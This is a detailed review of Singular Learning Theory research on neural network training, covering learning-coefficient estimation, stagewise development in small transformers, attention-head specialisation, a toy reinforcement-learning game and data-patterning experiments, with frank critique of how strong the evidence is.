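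The errors in this benchmark varied with how singular the solution was. Plain SGLD underestimated low values of λ, and RMSProp overestimated higher ones. Both errors exaggerate the difference between solutions, so the estimates are more reliable for ranking solutions than for measuring how far apart they are. Many researchers only need the ranking, because they want to know whether λ is higher at one checkpoint than at another.

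Nobody has fully explained why the method works. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the slope of the loss doesn't grow too quickly with distance. That assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers, and mathematicians have proved that a simpler version of the sampler diverges when the slope grows too quickly. Hitchcock and Hoogland found in experiments that the samplers still recover local information, and they list why this happens as an open problem.

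Deep linear networks also lack one kind of singularity. In these networks, λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best settings. For other losses λ can be lower, as in the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴. An estimator could pass every deep linear test and still be wrong on losses like this one. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that anyone extending their results to other models must account for this.

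### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues studied a tiny nonlinear network that trains in stages and has solutions whose λ is known exactly. The network is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and others introduced in 2022. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions.

The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time. It must compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct the original six. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in a plane, and each output has a bias, which the network adds before applying a ReLU. The network therefore has 18 parameters. If two arrows point in similar directions, the corresponding inputs are hard to tell apart, so good solutions spread the arrows out.

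The authors catalogued 18 families of solutions in which the tips of the main arrows form a regular polygon. One is a hexagon, two are pentagons and fifteen are squares that differ in their biases. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and neglects the sixth. The slope of the loss is zero at all of these solutions, though many are not the best available. The catalogue may be incomplete.

In the simplest cases, counting the directions that raise the loss and halving the total gives λ. The hexagon can rotate without changing the loss, but the other 17 directions raise it, so λ is 8.5. In the basic pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary, which frees another three directions and lowers λ to 7. Fixing that bias at a particular positive value produces the second pentagon, where λ is 8.5 again.

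The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at around 601 examples. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling from the Bayesian posterior with a more exact method than SGLD, using ten random datasets of each size. The switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. The formula's success at a few hundred examples is good evidence that it can be useful in practice. Below 400 examples, Chen and colleagues had trouble classifying the samples and advised against reading much into the comparison.

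Gradient descent matched this account only partly. Chen and colleagues started 30 training runs near a square to encourage transitions, and about a quarter of the runs had one. The loss plateaued at levels that matched solutions in the catalogue, and the estimated λ rose at every transition. As predicted, the runs generally moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss.

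The researchers saw eight different transitions in training. Their analysis suggested that a Bayesian learner would make six of them at some amount of data. The other two were inconclusive because the Bayesian transition would occur with so few examples that small errors could change the answer. Only one of the eight, from the basic pentagon to the second one, links two solutions whose λ is known exactly. The other seven involve squares, for which the researchers had to estimate λ. The loss is not analytic at the squares, so SLT's theorems do not strictly apply there.

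Even in the transition with known values, training and Bayesian learning took different routes. The second pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss. According to the paper's formula and figures, a Bayesian learner would start to prefer it to the basic pentagon at around 1,600 examples, but by then the hexagon would be more than 100 million times as probable as either. SGD moved to the second pentagon anyway, and no run went from a pentagon to the hexagon. The training data contained 1,000 examples, enough to make the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the basic pentagon under the formula. The theory described where training paused much better than it predicted where training would pause next.

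The model also allows a check of the estimator on a nonlinear network.

| Solution | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pentagon | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) | +10% |
| Second pentagon | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) | +17% |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) | +6% |

All three estimates are too high, though not by much compared with the variation between runs. The estimated gap between the basic pentagon and the hexagon is 1.3 instead of 1.5, which would move the predicted switch from 601 examples to about 540. An error this size would be tolerable for many purposes.

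Chen and colleagues got these figures by running the sampler ten times for each solution and discarding any run that spent more than 5% of its time at a lower loss than it started with. They chose step sizes by hand so that most runs would pass. The step sizes varied by a factor of 100 across the catalogue and were smallest for the most singular solutions.

They could not do this when following a training run, because they did not know in advance which solution the network would visit, so they used the same settings throughout. This gave negative estimates at the most singular squares. A negative λ is impossible, since it would mean the volume of good parameter values grew as the standard became stricter. The solutions still came out in the right order, so the rising staircase is probably real, but the height of each step is unreliable.

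### Networks without a known answer

Exact values of λ are also known for a few fairly simple models other than deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists several, including mixture models, three-layer networks, restricted Boltzmann machines and factor analysis, and studies how to calculate λ for models with two parameters. These models could provide further tests, including tests on kinds of singularity that deep linear networks lack. But nobody has an exact λ for a trained language model. Furman and Lau concluded that the accuracy of the estimates for nonlinear networks would remain unknown until there was "substantial new mathematical progress".

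Researchers can check whether the estimates are repeatable and change sensibly. Lau and colleagues trained a small language model with 3.3 million parameters ten times and got similar estimates each time. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The settings that produced better accuracy on new images also produced lower estimates of λ, which fits the idea that λ measures complexity. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and Lau and colleagues said they could not calibrate the ResNet values and relied on comparisons between similar models.

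Other studies show how much the estimates can depend on tuning. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) used Timaeus's software on a small network and, with the sampler calibrated for that network, estimated λ at 116.7 ± 2.2. With settings carried over from a network with a different activation function, the estimate was 157 ± 57. For a single inactive neuron, the estimate was negative, and no settings fixed it. The estimate for one block of the network was 147, higher than for the whole network, although holding the other weights fixed should normally lower λ.

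There are no standard settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differed by a factor of 300 across its five experiments. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) tried many combinations of settings until one produced healthy-looking loss plots at every selected checkpoint, and left the robustness of this procedure for future work. Such plots can rule out obvious failures but can't confirm that the answer is right.

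Studies of training face a further difficulty because most checkpoints are not at a minimum of the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges that λ is defined only at minima but applies the estimator throughout training. It justifies this by citing Chen and colleagues, who found the estimates reliable during training in a network with 18 parameters.

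## Watching small transformers train

One way to test SLT on an ordinary training run is to estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, note where the curve changes direction, and then examine what changed inside the network at those points. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this for two small transformers in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024).

### A small language model

A transformer is the type of network used in most modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers containing attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The language model in this study had two layers with eight heads each and about 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

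The researchers found the stages by smoothing the LLC curve and marking a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then used other measures to find out what the model learned in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Frequencies of pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences |
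| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Second half of the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The LLC values are tiny for a network with 3 million parameters. According to a later version of the paper, the sampler ran as if it had only 100 examples, so the values describe the loss landscape at a coarse scale. They are more useful for comparing checkpoints than for estimating λ itself.

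In LM1 the model learned which token tends to follow which, such as "le" after "strugg". Its predictions came closest to the true pair frequencies at the end of the stage. In LM2 it learned longer sequences, which required information about the order of the tokens. A transformer gets this information from its positional embedding, a set of weights for each position in the text. When the researchers deleted the positional embedding, the loss barely changed at checkpoints before step 900 but rose at later ones. This is good independent evidence that the model really did change at the boundary between LM1 and LM2.

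LM3 and LM4 produced induction heads, which repeat patterns from earlier in a text. Suppose a story mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "D" and raises the probability of "urs". The induction head, in the second layer, relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which adds information to each token about the one before it. The first "urs" therefore carries a record that it came after "D", and the induction head uses that record to find that "urs".

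In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others described induction heads and linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a passage. Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Previous-token heads began to form in stage LM3, and induction heads and in-context learning followed in LM4. But the heads involved had started to interact near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed, so a stage boundary doesn't necessarily show when a structure began to form.

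The loss fell by only 0.18 in LM3, or 4% of its total fall. The table implies that each doubling of steps reduced the loss by 0.40 to 0.47 throughout LM2, LM3 and LM4. A researcher with only the loss curve would therefore have had little reason to place a stage boundary at step 6,500 or 8,500. Four more runs with different random starting points also went through LM1 to LM4, although the later part of training varied more.

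### A network that infers a rule

The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and worked with numbers. Each sequence contained noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, and every sequence used a new rule. The network had to infer the rule from the earlier examples and use it to predict the next answer.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Guessing zero, the average answer |
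| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Inferring the rule from examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many scaling weights near the output fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Final convergence |

LR3 and LR4 took up more than half of training but accounted for less than 5% of the fall in loss. Over the same period, the LLC lost a third of what it had gained. A plausible reason is that many of the weights that rescale the network's internal signals dropped to zero, until the output depended on only a few dimensions. Weights tied to an unused dimension can change without affecting the output, which should lower λ. Hoogland and colleagues thought this might explain part of the decrease but did not consider the evidence conclusive.

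During the same two stages, the network improved slightly on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. Two standard measures of the loss landscape's curvature missed three of the four boundaries that the LLC detected in this network.

### Following individual heads

An LLC for a whole network can show that something changed, but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) narrowed the measurement in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies only one component's weights, such as those of a single attention head, and holds the rest of the network fixed. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two.

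Wang and colleagues tracked the weight-refined LLC of all 16 heads in the same small language model and used a standard algorithm to group the curves by shape. They also sorted the heads by function. Some attended to the previous token, some to the current token, and two were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because disabling them tended to make the model worse at predicting multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps.

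The two groupings of the heads matched. In the second layer, heads with a high LLC had memorised more multigrams, while those with a low LLC followed simple rules such as induction or closing brackets. This supports the idea that the LLC measures complexity. But the sample was small, and "multigram head" was the label for any head that fitted no other type.

Wang and colleagues then measured the heads' LLCs on code. Programs often repeat variable names and syntax, so they expected the induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, and the multigram heads a lower one. Both predictions were right. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head and looked at examples of the predictions that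 worsened most. For that head, more of the examples involved punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find what they call the multigram circuit. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams but does poorly on those that depend on combining heads from different layers. The researchers therefore compared each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model with its LLC on ordinary text. The two were similar early in training and began to separate around LM3, as though the heads were losing information about simple multigrams. Some heads were switching to other functions, which explained the change in their case. But the multigram heads in the first layer showed the same change, even though disabling them harmed multigram prediction throughout training.

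Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had started to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. They tested this on a second-layer head that helps to close brackets, by cutting off the information it received from the first-layer multigram heads. The cut made its predictions worse for nested brackets, such as quotation marks inside parentheses, from about the point in training they had expected. It had little effect by the end of training for brackets that were not nested. A separate measure of how strongly heads in different layers interact also rose among the multigram heads during LM4.

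Wang and colleagues used the LLC to decide where to look, then confirmed the result with methods that did not depend on it. This is better evidence for the LLC as a research tool than for SLT's account of training, because the experiment did not depend on SGD behaving like a Bayesian learner. Disabling heads at a series of checkpoints might have revealed the same circuit without the LLC. Wang and colleagues could not guarantee the accuracy of their LLC values and relied only on their relative order.

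*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed a model's development by mapping its susceptibilities in two dimensions over the course of training. Induction patterns separated from the others as the induction circuit formed, and the maps also showed a structure that researchers had not noticed before.

### Sorting lists

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studied a one-layer, two-head transformer trained to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. One of the two authors was affiliated with Timaeus. The network quickly learned to sort, while its LLC rose. At first, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell.

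Training often includes weight decay, which keeps the weights small and could simplify a network for reasons unrelated to SLT. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed it, the LLC still fell as the heads divided the numbers, although the division was less clean. They also compared the LLC with a simpler measure of complexity, the rank of the matrices that describe the heads. In one variant of the network, weight decay lowered the rank while the network still sorted with only 20% accuracy. The LLC started to fall later, when the heads specialised, so its fall did not merely reflect smaller weights.

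The spacing of the numbers affected which solution the network reached. In the original lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers reduced this to about 2.2, the heads first divided the numbers as before, but one head's share kept shrinking, and that head eventually switched to weakening the other head's copying signal. This behaviour, called copy-suppression, also occurs in the language model GPT-2. The LLC fell further than with the original lists, and the network did considerably worse on widely spaced numbers.

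The regression network also got worse on unusual inputs as it became simpler. Both cases resemble the feared outcome in which training settles on a shortcut that works only on familiar data. However, neither network became simpler in exchange for a higher training loss, which is the tradeoff that SLT describes.

Urdshals and Urdshals also tried to convert one solution into the other by changing the lists and continuing to train. A network whose heads had divided the numbers moved to copy-suppression, but a network with copy-suppression did not move back. SLT may explain this, since the copy-suppression solution had a much lower LLC and should be harder to leave. They also suggested an explanation that does not need SLT, which is that one head's share of the numbers can shrink gradually until it disappears, but there is no equally smooth way back.

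### From phase transitions to stages

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had originally made a bolder conjecture, that most of the sudden changes other researchers called phase transitions were phase transitions in SLT's exact sense. They also listed ways the programme might fail. Transitions might explain too little of the structure, happen too often to sort through, or involve too much of the network at once. Transitions might also produce isolated structures that never added up to an understanding of the whole network.

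The language model did not fit the conjecture well. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a March 2024 post introducing its authors' transformer results, acknowledged that a language model does not travel between isolated points where the slope of the loss is zero. Its loss had no series of plateaus, and the slope never came close to zero. The post defined a developmental stage as a period with a distinct pattern of change, which need not start or end suddenly. The stage LM4, for example, lasted 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the run.

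The measurements also give SLT only partial support. The LLC should normally rise when the loss falls, and it did in seven of the ten stages. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, both fell, which counts against the theory if the LLC stays down. Its drop in LM3 was small and was reversed in LM4, but its drops in LR3 and LR4 were large and mostly lasted until the end of training. SGD may have needed a long time to find the better solution, but in that case the free energy formula does not explain when or why the network moved.

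SLT also predicts that each later stage should reduce the loss less per unit of added LLC. In the regression network, the three stages with a rising LLC reduced the loss by 0.0150, 0.0148 and 0.0081 per unit, which is the predicted order, although the first two figures are almost equal. In the language model, the figures for LM1, LM2 and LM4 also fell in order, from 0.088 to 0.054 to 0.046, but the figure then rose to 0.19 in LM5. The LLC estimates were noisy late in training, so this could be an error, but the true rise in LLC during LM5 would have to be more than four times the estimate to restore the predicted order.

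The change of terms from phase transitions to stages was partly a correction, because the evidence did not fit the conjecture. The authors acknowledged this within eight months, in the post that announced their main result. But the new claim is much harder to refute, because almost any uneven curve levels off somewhere. The boundaries also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the researchers smooth the curve, whether they plot time on a logarithmic scale, and how flat a section must be to count as level. Urdshals and Urdshals chose their boundaries partly by eye and noted that the earlier study's approach would have left out the stage in which the heads overlap.

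Finding stages was therefore almost guaranteed, and the more informative test was whether anything inside the network changed at the boundaries. The positional embedding changed at the boundary at step 900. The results were weaker elsewhere. The paper calls the falling LLC in LM3 mysterious and reports no significant change in LM5, which covers two-thirds of the run. The researchers also ran their targeted analysis after they knew where the boundaries were. A stricter test would fix both the rule for drawing boundaries and the other measures in advance, then apply them unchanged to a new model.

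The 2024 post nevertheless said that the existence of stages "validates a major prediction of SLT". This overstates the result, because the prediction was about moves between solutions where the slope of the loss is zero. For this language model, the founding conjecture looks wrong or at least badly incomplete, though the LLC still proved useful. The first possible failure on the 2023 list concerned how much of a network's structure forms in transitions. The stages don't show this, because if they cover the whole run, every structure must form during one of them.

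If most changes are gradual, that may be good for safety. John Wentworth commented on the 2023 agenda that sudden changes are the dangerous ones, because people have time to see where a gradual change is heading. In a later review of the same post, Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be central. She thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation was important enough by itself.

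Ideally, a safety tool would warn of a change before it happens. When a reader asked about this in 2023, Daniel Murfet replied that training and test performance lag behind a transition, and that in his limited experience the learning coefficient gave an earlier sign that one was under way. He did not know whether the sign came early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

### Other measures and other groups

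Hoogland and colleagues checked their boundaries with another method. They recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, reduced them to a path in a few dimensions, and looked for sharp turns. In the language model, the sharp turns came at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The other two boundaries had no matching turn. The agreement was looser in the regression network, where the first turn came at step 2,500 and the nearest boundary was at step 1,000. They also warned that random walks can produce similar-looking curves.

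Researchers have found stages in language models without using the LLC. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with simple word statistics. The predictions first came to depend on the frequencies of single words, then more on five-word sequences. This shift resembles the move from short to longer patterns in LM1 and LM2, and it appeared in several types of network, including some non-transformers.

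Other groups found some abrupt changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) examined the words that small models produced and found a sudden change around steps 230 to 250 in all five runs. Fragments joined into complete words, and the number of incorrect words fell sharply. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found that two measures of the model's internal processing jumped together between steps 256 and 512. These studies show that the LLC is not necessary for detecting stages, so detecting them gives SLT little support over rival theories. The LLC's advantage is that researchers can use it without knowing beforehand which ability or structure to look for.

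Groups outside Timaeus have tested the LLC mainly on toy problems. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by researchers at several European institutions, used Timaeus's software to study modular addition. Small networks often memorise the training examples for this task and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. This matches SLT's prediction that the simpler of two solutions with similar loss is more likely. The researchers calculated the LLC from training data alone, so it gave information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

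A common measure of curvature followed almost the same path as the LLC until the networks had finished learning the rule. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose. The LLC was therefore no better than the older measure at detecting this transition, although it had been better in the regression transformer. The final LLC also grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width learned the rule, so it reflects the network's size as well as what the network has learned.

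Results were more mixed in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, a study by Anish Lakkapragada at Yale. Borrowing an idea from chemistry, he proposed that the time a network takes to make a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. He trained 500 networks on modular addition, of which 168 grokked. Their times followed the expected trend only weakly. He then trained 60 copies of the toy model of superposition and found the opposite trend, but it reversed again when he used a cruder method to identify the transitions. The timing formula was his own addition, so its failure would not refute SLT, but the reversal shows how much a conclusion can depend on how a researcher identifies the transitions.

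None of these studies repeats the language-model experiment, and it is unclear whether any outside group has. Cost should not be a great obstacle, since Hoogland and colleagues released their code and, for the additional language-model runs, reduced the LLC calculations to about two hours per run on one of Google's AI chips.

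## Experiments that change the data and predict the result

Researchers can divide almost any uneven training run into stages afterward, so watching a run is a fairly weak test of SLT. A stronger test is to use the theory to predict how changing the training data will change the network. Timaeus and its collaborators have run several such experiments, mostly on small networks.

### Memorising rules or inferring them

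In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) changed Hoogland and colleagues' regression task so that it had two good solutions. A small transformer still had to infer a hidden linear rule from 16 noisy examples per sequence. But the researchers drew the rules from a fixed list instead of using a new rule for every sequence, and they varied the list's length from 1 rule to 32,768.

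One solution is to memorise the list, compare the examples with every rule on it, and give most weight to the rules that fit best. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples alone and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

Suppose each rule is a slope, and the list contains the slopes 1 and 3. The first example has an input of 1 and an output of 1.2. At the experiment's noise level, the memorising solution puts nearly all its weight on a slope of 1, and ridge regression estimates 1.07. Now suppose the true slope is 2, which isn't on the list, and the output is 2.1. Ridge regression estimates 1.87, but the memorising solution can only mix the slopes it has stored, which gives 2.66. Memorising is better for rules on the list and worse for new ones.

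As the list gets longer, it more closely resembles the full range of possible rules, so a network gains less by memorising it. A longer list should also take more precisely set parameters to store, which raises the λ of the memorising solution. Ridge regression doesn't use the list, so its λ should stay about the same. Carroll and colleagues applied the free energy formula, which weighs loss against λ, and got different predictions for short, medium and long lists.

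| List | Memorising, compared with ridge regression | Predicted course of training | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Lower loss, lower λ | Memorises directly | 1 to 4 rules |
| Medium | Lower loss, higher λ | Learns ridge regression first, then memorises | 16 to 128 rules |
| Long | Slightly lower loss, much higher λ | Learns ridge regression and keeps it | 362 rules or more |

The researchers tested each network on new rules to see which solution it was using, because ridge regression does well on new rules and memorising does badly. With medium lists, the loss on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the network lost an ability it had learned. The loss started rising later for longer lists, at step 2,570 with 16 rules, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Networks trained on 6, 8, 182 or 256 rules fell between the types in the table.

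Most of this behaviour was already known. Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that networks stop memorising when the list is long enough, and Panwar and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the general solution could appear and then fade. The new evidence came from estimating the LLCs of the trained networks, a test the explanation could have failed. Memorising networks did have higher LLCs when their lists were longer. Their LLC also rose above that of ridge regression at about the list length where networks began to learn ridge regression before memorising. The networks' known behaviour did not guarantee that crossing, so it is good evidence for the explanation.

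Other parts of the explanation have less support. The LLC of memorising networks stopped rising at about 32 rules, perhaps because they had memorised longer lists only approximately. No network memorised a long list, so nobody could measure the "much higher λ" in the last row of the table. The LLC should also have risen during training as a network moved from ridge regression to memorising. It spiked at about the right time for some of the shorter medium lists, but for the longer ones the spike was weak or absent, possibly because all the networks' LLCs were falling around then for other reasons.

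The theory also implies that networks should eventually memorise the list of rules, however long it is, because memorising always gives a slightly lower loss. Networks trained on 362 or more rules never switched to memorising. They may have been too small to memorise so many rules, and smaller networks did stop memorising at slightly shorter lists. Too little training seems a less likely reason, since the turning point for 256 rules came at step 29,700 of 150,000. The networks may also have lost the ability to change, or SGD may depart from Bayesian learning here. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

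A simpler explanation for the delays is that memorising takes time. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Reddy on a related task, in which a network learns to use the examples in its input faster than it learns to memorise. A longer list would presumably take longer to memorise, so the later turning points do not favour SLT over this account. The main results also came from networks that all started with the same random weights, though the researchers tried three smaller designs.

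### Learning from rewards

Developers also train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives rewards instead of seeing correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues, extended SLT to this kind of training. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government research funder, paid for the work.

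They first had to replace the loss, because a reward is not a prediction that can be right or wrong. They used regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward under the agent's current policy (its way of choosing actions). After n attempts at the task, a policy with regret G has weight e^(−nG), just as a parameter setting with loss L has weight e^(−nL) in ordinary Bayesian learning.

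An agent's data also depend on its own behaviour, so attempts made under an old policy are not a representative sample of what a new policy would do. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each attempt by how likely the new policy was to produce it, relative to the old one. An attempt counted twice if the new policy was twice as likely to choose the same actions.

With these changes, they proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret takes the place of loss. The proof assumes that no single attempt can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. Games of chance generally break this assumption, because a lucky player can beat the best average. For suboptimal policies, the result needs a further condition that researchers must check case by case. That condition matters for the experiment because the agent's policies were suboptimal for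 much of its training.

The prediction is the same as for ordinary training, except that regret replaces loss. At each change of policy, regret should drop suddenly and the LLC should rise.

The test was a simple game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The game has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

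| Policy | Mean LLC over 25 runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 (6) |
| Head for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| Go directly to the cheese | 329 (85) |

As predicted, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose each time the policy changed. Once the mouse had learned to go directly to the cheese, its behaviour hardly changed, but the LLC slowly declined in every run. This fits the idea that training favours simpler solutions when several perform equally well.

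The second policy is a small example of the shortcut that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worried about. A developer who stopped training then would have an agent that looks for the corner, though the game rewards it for finding cheese. This simpler policy scored worse on the training objective but still lasted for a long stretch of training, which is the trade-off SLT describes. In the earlier studies of regression and sorting networks, the simpler solution did not have a higher training loss.

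The test was still lenient, because almost any sensible measure of complexity would rank these three policies in the same order. The researchers also chose the settings for the 25 runs because those settings most often produced two changes of policy, so the runs don't show how common the pattern is.

Elliott and colleagues varied the game more widely, trying 12 combinations of how often the cheese was placed at random and how strongly the agent preferred quick rewards, with 14 or 15 runs of each. In some combinations the agent skipped the corner policy. They fitted a formula to the results that gave the time of the move from the first policy to the second with an error of at most 9.1%. Because the formula was fitted to these results and contains neither regret nor λ, its accuracy is not evidence for or against SLT. A direct test would be to calculate the ratio of the gap in λ to the gap in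 regret for each combination, then check whether the agents with higher ratios moved later.

### How a component responds to data

These experiments treated each network as a whole. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to predict how a small change in the data will affect one part of a network. The idea comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field. Here, the change in the data corresponds to the field. SFF, Open Philanthropy and Manifund's regranting programme funded the work.

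To measure the susceptibility of an attention head, researchers vary its weights with the sampler, as they do for a refined LLC. Let φ be the amount by which each variation raises the ordinary loss, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over many variations. Multiplying ⟨φ⟩ by a constant gives the head's refined LLC. Now suppose a fraction h of the training data is replaced with another kind, such as computer code. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average responds:

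χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Here nβ is a setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Measuring this rate directly would mean running the sampler again on many mixtures of data. Fortunately, the same number can be calculated from samples taken with the original data:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

ΔL is the loss on code minus the ordinary loss, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

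For example, suppose four variations of a head's weights give these results:

| Variation | Rise in ordinary loss (φ) | Loss on code minus ordinary loss (ΔL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The covariance is 0.00025, so χ is −0.00025. Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30, so the slope of ⟨φ⟩ is 30 × −0.00025, or −0.0075. If code replaced 10% of the data, ⟨φ⟩ should fall by 0.00075, from 0.025 to 0.02425. It should fall because changes that harm the head's performance on ordinary text harm it even more on code, so the sampler makes those changes less often when the data contains more code.

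Researchers can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token in its context. Baker and colleagues take a value below the head's average as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a value above it as a sign that the head works against that prediction, perhaps by favouring a different token. They found no simple relation between these values and the results of an older method, which identifies such roles from a component's direct effect on the output.

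They tested the method on the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, using 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, and looked for the main patterns in how the 16 heads responded. The largest pattern, which all the heads shared, concerned where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs they examined.

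The calculation used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit, so rediscovering the circuit is a success. But that pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the researchers recognised it because they already knew the circuit. Finding an unknown structure from such a weak signal would be harder. The researchers considered sampling quality their main limitation and wrote that the effect of the sampling settings "remains poorly understood".

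*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to a model with 14 million parameters and found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens. About half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool that works very differently. The overlap suggests that susceptibilities detect something real. The rest could be structures that the autoencoders missed or groupings of little importance to the model.

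### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to its data, researchers can try to work backwards from the response they want. George Wang and Daniel Murfet did this in *Patterning*, pursuing a kind of control over training that Timaeus had held out to its donors. Their starting point is

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists small changes in the amounts of different kinds of data and dμ lists the resulting changes in the network's structures. χ is a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each structure and a column for each kind of data. To get a desired change, they calculate

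dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. For example, suppose a structure has a response of 3 to one kind of data and 1 to another, and the goal is to raise it by 1. The smallest change that does this is to increase the first kind by 0.3 and the second by 0.1 (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1).

They first tried to speed up or delay the induction circuit. They measured how the heads in a trained model responded to each token, then scored the tokens using the pattern that Baker and colleagues had linked to the circuit. Next, they multiplied the loss weight of the tokens most associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models at each setting.

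With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the model's response to induction patterns was about a tenth of its normal size. With the normal weight, models usually developed one induction head and sometimes two. With a weight of 4, the circuit formed earlier, its induction heads matched repeated text more strongly, and models often developed three of them.

As a side effect, removing the induction tokens altered the response to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. On the original data, the model with normal weights had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. This is expected, because repeated sequences are common in text and useful for prediction.

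The result matches the prediction, but one could have guessed its direction without SLT, because a network that never learns from examples of a pattern is unlikely to build a circuit for it. Baker and colleagues had already defined an induction pattern as a repeated pair of tokens whose second token is otherwise unlikely to follow the first. Someone could use this simple rule to find the tokens and reweight them without calculating any susceptibilities. The *Patterning* experiment compared different weights, but it did not test this way of choosing the tokens, which takes less computation.

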